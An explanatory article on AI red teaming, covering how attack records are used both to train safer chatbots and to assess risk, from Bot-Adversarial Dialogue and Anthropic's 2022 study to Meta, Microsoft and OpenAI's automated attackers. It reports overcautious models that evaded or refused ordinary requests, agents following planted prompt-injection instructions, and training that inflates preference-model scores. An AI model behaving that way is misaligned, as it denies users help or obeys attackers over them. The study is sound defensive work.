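# AI red teaming as a source of training data and as independent assessment

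## What are the two uses of AI red teaming?

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures. A tester might try to get a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice or reveal another customer's details, and record every conversation in which the attempt worked. AI companies do this to their own products before releasing them, and governments, contractors and academic researchers do it too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse", and adds that red teams often look for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour.

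Developers can use the record of failures to train the model to behave better when somebody tries the same thing again. They or others can also use it to assess how risky the model is, for instance before deciding whether to release it. Developers often want both uses from one exercise, but whether they can have both depends partly on how language models learn.

### How a chatbot learns, and how people test it

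A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given an input, called a prompt, it writes a likely continuation one small piece at a time. A chatbot is a language model that a developer has trained further so that its continuations are useful answers.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains a working model on additional examples. If the chatbot gave a harmful answer to some prompt, the developer can pair the prompt with a better answer and fine-tune on the pair. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the better answer more likely. The same parameters also produce the answers to every other prompt, so the change affects other answers too. It may affect only answers to prompts that closely resemble the example, or it may affect many more, and the developer has to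 test the model to find out.

Writing good answers by hand is slow, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose one. Developers therefore show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, or which is less harmful. From many such comparisons they train a second model, the preference model, which gives any reply a score. In the usual form, the gap between two scores sets the predicted probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

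P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. The developer then has the chatbot write replies and the preference model score them, and trains the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

When red teaming is used for assessment, the most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce a reply judged harmful. If 10 of 200 attempts work, the rate is 5 per cent. The rate depends on the model, but also on how the testers attacked and who decided which replies were harmful. Beginners and specialists can get very different rates from the same chatbot.

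Developers also need test prompts that the model has never trained on. They keep these prompts, called a held-out set, out of the training data and away from the people who train the model. When test prompts get into the training data, scores come out too high, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming to the tactical war games of the Prussian military in the early nineteenth century. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

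In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board task force of US defence advisers defined red teaming broadly enough to cover both improvement and judgement. It said that an organisation sets up a red team to challenge the organisation's own plans, programmes and assumptions, and so "reduce an enterprise's risks and increase its opportunities". The task force counted as red teams groups that play the enemy, groups that play devil's advocate, and groups that provide judgement independent of the organisation's normal processes.

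The Defense Science Board task force's examples each lean towards one of the two uses. The Air Force's red team counted it a success when its data changed a development plan or an acquisition programme. In missile defence, one sort of red team worked out what countermeasures an enemy might build, usually with little contact with the engineers. Its results mostly went into what the agency called "evaluate-to" threats, rather than the "design-to" threats that came from intelligence. The task force noted that the "evaluate-to" threats tended to have little effect on the programme. The department had something like a separate test, but that separation meant the builders learned little from it.

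One of its historical cases is the war game in which the Japanese Combined Fleet rehearsed its plan for Midway in May 1942. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. Officers can still learn a plan from a game run like that, but they can't use it to assess whether the plan will work against an enemy.

The task force seems to have cared more about improvement. It drafted a memorandum for the Secretary of Defense to send throughout the department that included the sentence "Red teams are not an oversight function." Feffer and colleagues cite a similar warning from Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

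Computer security inherited the same mixture. NIST's *red team* entry, in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduces the definition from the official glossary for US national security systems. There a red team is a group with authority to imitate an adversary's attacks, and its objective is to improve cybersecurity by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. The neighbouring entry, NIST's *red team exercise*, has a different emphasis: the exercise is a simulated attack that provides "a comprehensive assessment" of an organisation's security capabilities. In NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* both purposes share a sentence. Organisations can use the results to improve security awareness and training, and to assess whether their controls work. (The training meant there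 is the training of staff.)

The US Department of Defense separates the jobs more carefully. Its instruction on cyber red teams, DoD (2024), gives them three roles:

- As testers, they attack systems that the department is still acquiring, and may work openly with the systems' owners.
- As assessors, they attack live networks while only a few trusted people know what they are doing.
- As aggressors, they play the enemy in exercises, at a pace that suits the trainees, and give feedback afterwards.

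After an exercise or assessment, the tested organisation must plan how and when it will fix the problems found. It must also reset the network for future exercises and assessments, including destroying any technical references that list the red team's internet addresses and signatures. The instruction gives no further reason, but defenders who kept the list could block that team next time without being any safer against anyone else.

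AI developers borrowed the term from computer security and use it more loosely. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". It didn't specify what to do with the flaws. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, treats red teaming strictly as measurement: "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". Anthropic's 2022 study of red teaming, however, included updating the model in its definition. People also disagree about whether a red team has to be independent of the developer. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and the research literature, and found that the purpose was often vague and that the decisions that followed varied widely.

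*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is best understood as a specialised descendant of cybersecurity red teaming and should adopt more of its established practice. The argument has considerable merit, but the two fields often differ in how they repair the faults a red team finds. When a red team breaks into a network, engineers read the report, then find and fix the fault without using the attack itself. With a language model, the developer often makes the repair from the record of the attack. The closest equivalent in network security may be the list of signatures that the Department of Defense wants destroyed.

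### Forty failures

Suppose a company has built a chatbot for the general public and plans to release it next month. Eight testers attack it for two weeks and collect 40 conversations in which it gave a harmful reply. In 25 the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, in 10 it abused a group of people, and in 5 it disclosed private information. Most of the medical conversations come from one tester, who noticed on the third day that the chatbot handled medical questions badly and kept asking them.

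The team that trains the chatbot is glad to have the 40 examples and wants more. It wants them to be varied, because 25 examples of bad medical advice may do little for the way the chatbot handles private data. Since 40 examples are not many for fine-tuning, the team will probably ask the testers to write several hundred variations on each. It also wants labels that record what kind of harm each reply did, how serious it was, and what the chatbot should have written instead. To train a preference model, it needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the less harmful one marked, and a list of bad conversations supplies only one half of each pair. Failed attempts interest the team less, except as examples of replies worth keeping. From its point of view, the tester who stayed with medicine did the right thing and should do more of the same with two colleagues.

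The executive who has to approve the release, however, first asks how many attempts the testers made to get the 40 conversations in which an attack succeeded. If they made 400, the attack success rate is 10 per cent. If they made 40,000, it is 0.1 per cent. If nobody counted the attempts, the rate can't be calculated.

If the testers did keep count and made 1,000 attempts, the success rate is 4 per cent. If those attempts were a random sample of a larger population of attacks, the rate for that population is probably between 3 and 5 per cent. This is a rate per attempt, and attackers can try again. Someone with an independent 4 per cent chance on each try has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.96^50). The same 4 per cent is therefore more worrying for a company that expects persistent attackers than for one that expects mostly casual users.

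She also wants to know how much time the testers had, what they knew about the chatbot, which tools they used and what they counted as harmful. Without these details, no other team can repeat the exercise on the next version and compare the results. Above all, she wants the 1,000 attempts to resemble what people will do to the chatbot after release. But 25 of the 40 failures were medical because one diligent tester concentrated on that subject, and they may have little to do with what the public will ask. Feffer and colleagues report that some testers with limited time kept probing the same risk area because it was easy to get harmful output there. A plan that fixed the number of attempts on each subject in advance would have been more useful to her, though it would probably have found fewer failures for the training team.

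Some uncertainty would remain under any plan. As CSET points out, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. Its results also describe what happened under particular conditions at a particular time. The executive can accept this uncertainty if she knows what those conditions were.

The training team and the executive disagree about how the testers should spend their two weeks, and a larger budget might satisfy both. The harder problem is that they want the same 40 conversations. Suppose the training team fine-tunes the chatbot on all of them, and the testers then run the 40 attacks again, which is known as a replay test. This time 38 get harmless replies. The executive can't conclude from this that the chatbot is about twenty times safer, because the result could be the same whether it learned to handle a whole range of attacks more safely or learned to handle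 these 40 and little else. Before the fine-tuning, the 40 conversations were evidence of how the chatbot responds to attacks it has never trained on, which are mostly what it will face after release. Once it has trained on them, replaying them no longer provides that evidence. The executive could ask for 20 of them as a held-out set, but then the training team has only 20 to work with, and the company has 20 known failures that it has chosen not to train on.

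## What did the first attack datasets for harmlessness training show?

For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory paid crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online, to goad chatbots into saying offensive things. They used some of the conversations to train a safety system and set others aside to test it. They called the collection Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

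Each worker chatted with a bot for 14 turns and marked every reply as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe reply, the worker also guessed how much of the population would find it unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting attack dataset, a collection of labelled adversarial conversations, held 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 utterances from workers and bots. About 40 per cent of the utterances were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Xu and colleagues put 5,080 dialogues into a training set, 513 into a validation set, which developers use to choose settings during training, and the remaining 191 into a test set.

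### Build it, break it, fix it

The work extended an earlier method from the same laboratory. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers attack a classifier instead of a chatbot. The workers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that got through, then asked workers to attack the new version.

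Workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Because the workers wrote new messages each time, the fall is good evidence that retraining did more than teach the classifier to recognise earlier messages.

Dinan and colleagues then asked workers to write an offensive reply within a conversation, where a harmless-looking sentence can be hurtful because of what came before it. The workers' average score rose to 2.89, even though the classifier had by then trained on all three rounds. The classifier had become harder to fool with single messages, but much of that gain disappeared when the form of the attack changed.

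Dinan and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the stored messages, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that are flagged. On messages from the third round, the second-round classifier scored 0 and its retrained successor scored 59.9. The second-round classifier scored 0 because the researchers had kept only offensive messages that it had missed. Its score therefore doesn't show how often it failed, just as a list of 40 failures doesn't show a chatbot's failure rate.

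A fairer comparison used two classifiers, each trained on 2,400 offensive messages. On the three adversarial rounds together, the classifier trained on messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier scored 41.8, while the one trained on adversarial messages scored 67.6. Ordinary offensive messages were a poor substitute for attacks, partly because they contained far more profanity and were easier to spot.

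### Testing a chatbot on other chatbots' attackers

Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue training set together with older data. On the adversarial test set it reached an F1 of 80.8, while the next best classifier reached 61.5. The researchers attributed the gap to theirs being the only classifier trained on data closely resembling the test. The new data apparently helped little on three older test sets, where the classifier did about as well as the others. On the messages from the build-it-break-it work, it scored 83.9, while a classifier of the same size trained without the new data scored 85.9.

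The team then attached the classifier to a chatbot. If the classifier flagged either the user's message or the chatbot's draft reply, the system changed the subject. The human evaluation used 180 adversarial conversations that were not in the training data. The researchers cut each one short, had every system write the next reply, and had three people judge each reply.

The chatbot alone gave a safe reply in 55.0 per cent of cases. A classifier trained only on the older data raised this to 87.2 per cent (157 of 180 replies), and the new classifier raised it to 94.4 per cent (170 of 180). In ordinary conversation, the new system changed the subject in only 0.3 per cent of its replies, so the improvement didn't come from changing the subject constantly. People who compared it with the unprotected chatbot found the two about equally engaging.

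Held-out conversations and human judges made this a respectable test. However, the 180 conversations came in equal numbers from attacks on six chatbots, none of which had the new classifier. The six included the unprotected chatbot and the one with the older classifier, so attackers had had a chance to find ways around the older classifier but not the new one. New attacks on the chatbot with the new classifier would probably have given a figure below 94.4 per cent.

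Xu and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks because their attackers got better with practice, both within a conversation and from one task to the next. Revised instructions also raised the rate of unsafe replies, and workers who did well on their first task were more likely to come back. Two chatbots could therefore get different failure rates because one faced more experienced attackers. A fixed set exposed every system to the same attacks, but attackers could not adapt to the system being tested.

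The researchers also used a classifier to judge replies, which was cheaper, but only for chatbots that had no classifier built in. For chatbots that already used one to screen their replies, they insisted on human judges. They warned that if the same classifier also judged the replies, the system "will appear to be perfect", and if a different one did, the results would depend heavily on how similar the two were. A similar problem came up two years later in a much larger study.

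### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The AI company Anthropic collected the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) defined red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs". They set out to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs in a single project.

They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who attacked chatbots of three sizes: 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (2.7B, 13B and 52B for short). At each size there were four types:

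- The plain model was a language model with one example conversation in its prompt, to make it behave like a chatbot.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling system had a prompted model write 16 replies, scored them with a preference model, and showed the worker the two that scored as least harmful.
- The reward-trained model began as a prompted model and then went through reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as the reward.

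The workers didn't know which chatbot they were talking to. Before each conversation, they wrote a short description of what they planned to try. At every turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Showing two replies gave the worker two chances per turn to find a failure, and it gave the researchers the labeled pairs needed to train a preference model. At the end, the worker rated how successful the attack had been on a scale from 0 to 4.

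The attacks were very unevenly spread:

| Size | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | Reward-trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.7B | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13B | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52B | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

Nearly half of all the attacks were on the 52B prompted model, because Ganguli and colleagues needed them as training data. Attackers rated about 35 per cent of their attempts as successful, but this overall rate is hard to use because it combines attacks on twelve chatbots in proportions that suited the training team.

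### From attack to reward

The 17,739 attacks on the 52B prompted model supplied the harmlessness comparisons for the preference model, which learned to give a lower score to the reply in each pair that the worker had marked as more harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this training in detail. The first batch of data contained 42,000 red-team comparisons and 44,000 comparisons in which workers had asked for ordinary help and chosen the more helpful reply. A preference model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, because the least harmful reply is often an unhelpful one.

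The rejection-sampling system used the finished preference model as a filter and left the chatbot's parameters alone. The reward-trained models used it to change the parameters. In the setup that Bai and colleagues describe, the chatbot wrote replies to prompts from the comparison data, and to further prompts that a language model had generated. The red-team conversations therefore entered the process twice, as comparisons for the preference model and as prompts for the chatbot to practise on. The reward for each reply was:

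total reward = preference-model score − λ × D

Here D measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, and D was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in score changes the predicted preference between two replies from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. The penalty therefore did very little to stop the chatbot from moving towards whatever the preference model scored highly.

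### The same preference model as trainer and judge

Ganguli and colleagues measured the attacks in two ways. They used the attacker's own rating, and they scored each of the chatbot's replies with the preference model, taking the lowest score as an estimate of the worst moment in the conversation.

The two measures differed on whether larger models were harder to attack. By the preference model's scores, the reward-trained models became clearly harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend. By the attackers' ratings, no type showed a clear trend with size. The abstract reports the preference model result, that reward-trained models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale".

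However, developers had trained these chatbots to get high scores from the same preference model that evaluated them. If that model wrongly gave a high score to any reply that began with an apology, training would make the chatbot apologise more and its scores would rise, but the model would be unable to detect the mistake. Ganguli and colleagues briefly acknowledged this in a footnote, saying that training had explicitly maximised harmlessness, so they expected these models' scores to reflect that "by design".

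Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, and used one to train a chatbot and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. The gap may understate how inflated those scores were, because both preference models learned from the same pool of workers and could share the same mistakes. At an earlier stage of the project, Bai and colleagues also found that their chatbot's harmlessness scores had climbed to the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from and its scores were therefore least reliable.

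The trend is even harder to interpret because each reward-trained chatbot learned from a preference model of its own size. Bai and colleagues found that chatbots which learned from smaller preference models eventually did poorly when the 52B one scored them. If the 52B preference model scored all of the attacks, the largest chatbot had an advantage because it had learned from the same model that scored it. But larger preference models were also more robust, so the largest chatbot may really have been better trained. The rejection-sampling systems are some evidence that the trend isn't purely an artefact of the pairing, since they were paired with preference models in the same way and their scores didn't rise with size.

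Reusing the data may also have affected a smaller result. Ganguli and colleagues were puzzled that the prompted model scored as more harmful than the plain model at 52B but at no other size. The 52B prompted model is the one whose conversations were used to train the preference model. Those conversations continued from the replies that workers had marked as more harmful, and the preference model had learned to score those replies low. This might explain the anomaly, though the effect could be small, since Bai and colleagues typically trained preference models on only one pass through the data.

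### How much of the result survives

The circularity is in the scoring. People made new attacks by talking to the reward-trained models, so in that respect the study was a stronger test than Facebook's replies to stored conversations. The preference model also had some validity outside its own data. When Bai and colleagues ran it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, it gave significantly lower scores to the replies that Facebook's annotators had labelled harmful. It is therefore reasonable to use it to score chatbots that weren't trained against it, and to use it with more caution on those that were.

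The attackers' ratings, which don't depend on the preference model's scores, also showed that models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack. The ratings showed no discernible difference between the plain and prompted models either. This surprised the researchers because prompting had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. They suggested that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people in conversation.

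Human evidence also supports the reward training. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare replies from different models side by side. Chatbots trained on both helpfulness and red-team data were judged much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone, which were far easier to red-team. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) repeats this conclusion in its summary of the earlier work. There is therefore a fairly strong case that training on attacks made these chatbots less harmful. The circular measure mainly weakens the claim that the benefit grew with model size and any attempt to use the scores to estimate the remaining risk.

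The attackers' ratings don't refute that claim, however, because raters disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the transcripts, half from the 52B prompted model and half from the 52B reward-trained one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With the original attacker included as a fourth rater, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Without the attacker, the second figure rose to 0.55. The researchers described the agreement as "poor to fair".

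Random disagreement of this sort would mostly average out over the 2,000 or more attacks on each reward-trained model, but a shift in the workers' standards wouldn't. Someone who has struggled for four turns against a cautious chatbot may give a high rating to a mildly bad reply that they would have rated low from a less cautious one. The attacks also weren't fully independent of each other, because about 50 workers made about 80 per cent of them. Ganguli and colleagues found that differences in the workers' skill or in the harmfulness of their plans couldn't explain the main results, but the preference model was still not independent of the chatbots it trained. A better test of the trend would have been for reviewers to score a sample from all three model sizes without knowing which chatbot they were reading.

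### Missing attacks and evasive replies

The dataset also had gaps that no scoring method could fill. Anthropic's own staff, probing the models informally, found that what they called role-play attacks could succeed against the reward-trained model, but none of the 38,961 attempts used them. None involved computer code either, although the models had trained partly on code. Some workers asked for dangerous technical information, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the answers. Others, who earned more by finishing more tasks, reused a template with small changes. A preference model trained on this data had little or no direct evidence about the missing attacks, and an average score over the same data didn't count them.

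Ganguli and colleagues thought that the rejection-sampling systems were hard to attack partly because they were evasive. A chatbot that avoids the question gives the attacker nothing harmful to report, so it gets a low harm score however useless it is. Bai and colleagues had seen an extreme form of this evasiveness in early reward-trained models, which recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

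The researchers traced the problem partly to the instruction to choose the more harmful reply. This helped workers find failures, since they could follow a bad conversation as far as it would go. But it also meant that conversations kept getting worse after the first turn, so the preference model's training data contained few good answers to harmful requests. The model learned what the chatbot should avoid, and a flat refusal was an easy way to do that. The researchers wanted the chatbot to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, an approach they called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and recommended that workers in future projects usually choose the better reply.

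## How do developers turn red-team findings into training data?

A record of successful attacks contains many examples of what a model should not do and few of what it should do instead. Developers have to supply the better replies themselves, and they usually do so as one step in a loop:

1. Testers, or a program, attack the current model.
2. A person or another model judges each reply.
3. The developer keeps the attacks that worked and removes duplicates.
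4. Someone writes a better reply to each one, or a model generates it.
5. The developer trains the model on the new examples, usually mixed with ordinary tasks so that it keeps its other abilities.
6. The attacks begin again on the new model.

If Mₜ is the model in round t, the collection that comes out of step 3 is

Dₜ = all pairs (x, y) where Mₜ gave reply y to attack x and the judge found y harmful

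and training on a repaired version of Dₜ produces Mₜ₊₁. An attack that Mₜ resisted never enters Dₜ, so the collection records the weaknesses of one model at one time. It also contains the judge's mistakes. If the judge marks harmless replies as harmful, the next model may learn to refuse harmless requests.

### Four routes into training

The most direct method is imitation, in which developers fine-tune the model on better replies that people write. Meta began this way with Llama 2, the family of language models it released in 2023. Its annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw unsafe replies, then wrote a safe and helpful reply to each. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

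A model can also generate the replies. Meta put a safety instruction in front of an adversarial prompt, had Llama 2 answer, and trained it on that answer with the instruction removed. The model learned to answer as if the instruction were still there. Some of these answers were vague, so Meta kept one only if its preference model scored it above the answer Llama 2 gave without the instruction.

Preference pairs are another route. Llama 2's annotators wrote an adversarial prompt and chose the safest of several replies, whereas Anthropic's workers in 2022 had chosen the more harmful one. Meta trained a safety preference model on these choices and used the same prompts again in reinforcement learning. For Llama 3 it used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate preference model. This method keeps the formula that turns a gap between two scores into a probability, but defines the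 score of a reply as

score = β × log(probability of the reply now / probability before this training)

where β is a constant. Training raises the score of the better reply relative to the worse one, so a red-team failure can serve directly as the worse half of a pair.

A developer can instead leave the chatbot unchanged and train a filter, as Facebook's researchers did in 2020. A filter can learn from unedited harmful replies because its job is to recognise them. Llama Guard 3, the filter that Meta released with Llama 3, cut violations in English by 86 per cent when it screened both users' prompts and the model's replies. It also roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests.

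In the newest of the four routes, developers train the model against an automated attacker and reward it each time it resists. Several large developers now do this in production.

### Meta's two measures of progress

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, red-teamed Llama 2. They worked in small teams, each on one kind of harm or attack, and labelled every conversation with the type and degree of risk. After each exercise, Meta used some of the data for fine-tuning and preference-model training. It repeated the exercise on new versions of the model over several months.

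Meta measured how often testers found prompts that drew a violating reply. For the 7B model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour over several rounds, so the average time to find a failure rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours. Each measurement came from a new search for failures in the changed model. Meta also reran prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and on average a new version resisted 90 per cent of them.

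The hourly count is the better evidence of improvement because testers could try new attacks, but it also depends on the testers. If they had run out of ideas, the count would have fallen even without any retraining. If they had improved with practice, as Facebook's crowdworkers did, the count would understate the model's progress. The replay figure is harder to interpret because Meta had trained the new versions on data from the same exercises, probably including some of the replayed prompts.

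Meta also tested how extra safety data affected the model's other behaviour. It trained six versions on the same 900,000 or so examples of ordinary help, plus a different share of about 100,000 safety examples for each, from none to all. Versions with more safety data scored as much safer and no less helpful on Meta's preference models, though training had optimised for this kind of score. They also refused more legitimate requests. Such refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent even with all the safety data, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous.

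In 2024, Meta used red-team findings to improve both the safety training data and the benchmarks for Llama 3. Meta also generated attacks automatically, partly with Rainbow Teaming, a method that searches for varied attacks. The benchmarks had more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language, including harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Adding new findings to a benchmark is sensible because an old benchmark may not test weaknesses that its writers didn't know about, but it makes earlier and later scores hard to compare. The benchmark and the training data may also both lack whatever the red team overlooked.

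### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft trained its small Phi-3 models for safety in repeated "break-fix" cycles, described in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). In each cycle, the training team made several candidate models and used benchmarks to choose which to send to a central red team that worked independently of it. When the red team reported a weakness, the training team built a dataset to address it and used the data for imitation or preference training, whichever worked better.

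After several rounds, the models gave 75 per cent fewer harmful replies, on average, to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft warns that the percentages of harmful replies are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to elicit such replies. The reduction may be inflated too, since the training team built some of its data from the same red team's reports. When the red team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a successor, in four languages, the model resisted common attacks, but one multi-turn strategy still worked in all four.

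### A loop that software runs

People made most of the decisions in Meta's and Microsoft's cycles, but *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates many of them. Three automated attack methods run on a pool of harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public attack dataset. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scores each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the program keeps only the attacks that scored 5. Short trial runs, which by default use 512 successful attacks from one source, then compare combinations of attack source and training method. Up to two combinations go on to full training.

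A candidate can replace the current model only if it is safer on the validation requests. It must also score no more than three percentage points below the original model at following instructions and at answering harmless requests. The program picks the qualifying candidate with the largest safety gain and attacks it in the next round. The loop stops when no candidate qualifies, or after three rounds.

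Zheng and colleagues kept 128 WildJailbreak requests out of the training data and used them to choose between candidates. The final test used a separate set of 2,000. They also excluded HarmBench, another public attack dataset, from training. For a harder test they used X-Teaming, an automated attacker that adapts over several turns and had supplied none of the training attacks. The attack success rates, in per cent, changed as follows:

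| Model | Rounds accepted | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | X-Teaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05 → 0.45 | 3.75 → 0.00 | 80.50 → 16.98 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15 → 2.60 | 53.50 → 3.00 | 100.00 → 27.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15 → 0.70 | 33.25 → 2.00 | 98.74 → 37.74 |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 64.78 → 43.40 |

The X-Teaming results are the most informative, because that attacker made new attacks on each retrained model. Its average success rate fell from 86.01 to 31.45 per cent, a large improvement, but it still elicited nearly a third of the harmful behaviours it tried to. Safin-1 did badly against X-Teaming even though it scored almost perfectly on WildJailbreak.

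On a further test, H-CoT, attack success rates fell from 72–100 per cent to 0–18 per cent. That test had only 50 requests, and the program had used them to choose between candidates whenever a model's WildJailbreak rate was already below 5 per cent. At that point, the 128 validation requests produced too few failures to measure progress. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the H-CoT results are therefore "not independent held-out evidence".

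The scoring is also a reason for some caution, because GPT-4o judged both the attacks used in training and the final results, and only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. A reply that contained explicitly prohibited content but didn't fully satisfy the request scored 4, so it counted as resistance.

### Attackers that learn

OpenAI has gone further and trained its own attackers, mainly to protect AI agents, systems that browse, send email or run code for a user. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them instead of the user's.

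OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker for the company's browser agent. The attacker is trained with reinforcement learning and can test a draft attack on a simulated agent, see the agent's reasoning and revise the attack. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, which gives its attacker an advantage over theirs. The company continuously trains new versions of the agent against this attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail", and by December 2025 had released one of them to all Atlas users. It also uses the attack records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

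In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of the same idea at OpenAI. They argue that existing collections of attacks are so small that models quickly overfit to them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. They train an attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. In each round, a program chooses a task, a goal for the attacker and one place where it may interfere, such as a single search result. GPT-Red experiments on the defender and submits an attack. It earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal and stays within the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

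OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

To test GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each type of task, and all coding tasks, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks in these held-out sets. In a new campaign under the conditions of a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts.

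These tests used new attacks and often new tasks, but the attacker was still GPT-Red. If GPT-Red favours certain strategies, GPT-5.6 has been trained heavily against them. The model also resisted every stored attack that people had written for the competition; one apparent success was a grading error. That result doesn't depend on GPT-Red, but people wrote those attacks against older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

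Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, exposing Claude to prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewarding it for recognising and refusing them. It adds classifiers that scan whatever the agent reads. An internal attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of 8.0 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, and 1.4 per cent after Anthropic added its improved safeguards. The company says even a rate of about 1 per cent is a meaningful risk.

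Automated systems are probably the better source of large amounts of training data, while people may still be better at finding new categories of attack for automated attackers to work on. Anthropic says that people "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". OpenAI seems to disagree, reporting that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the competition's scenarios, while human testers did so in 13 per cent. But the competition had fixed the scenarios in advance, which left less room for the creativity Anthropic describes, and Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

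Google continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models, and used what it learned to fine-tune Gemini 2.5. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They don't think this training is enough by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack.

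### Good training data is a poor sample

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. To get attacks varied enough for training, they used many defenders with different weaknesses. Meta found that safety training in English didn't transfer readily to other languages, and collected data for each language.

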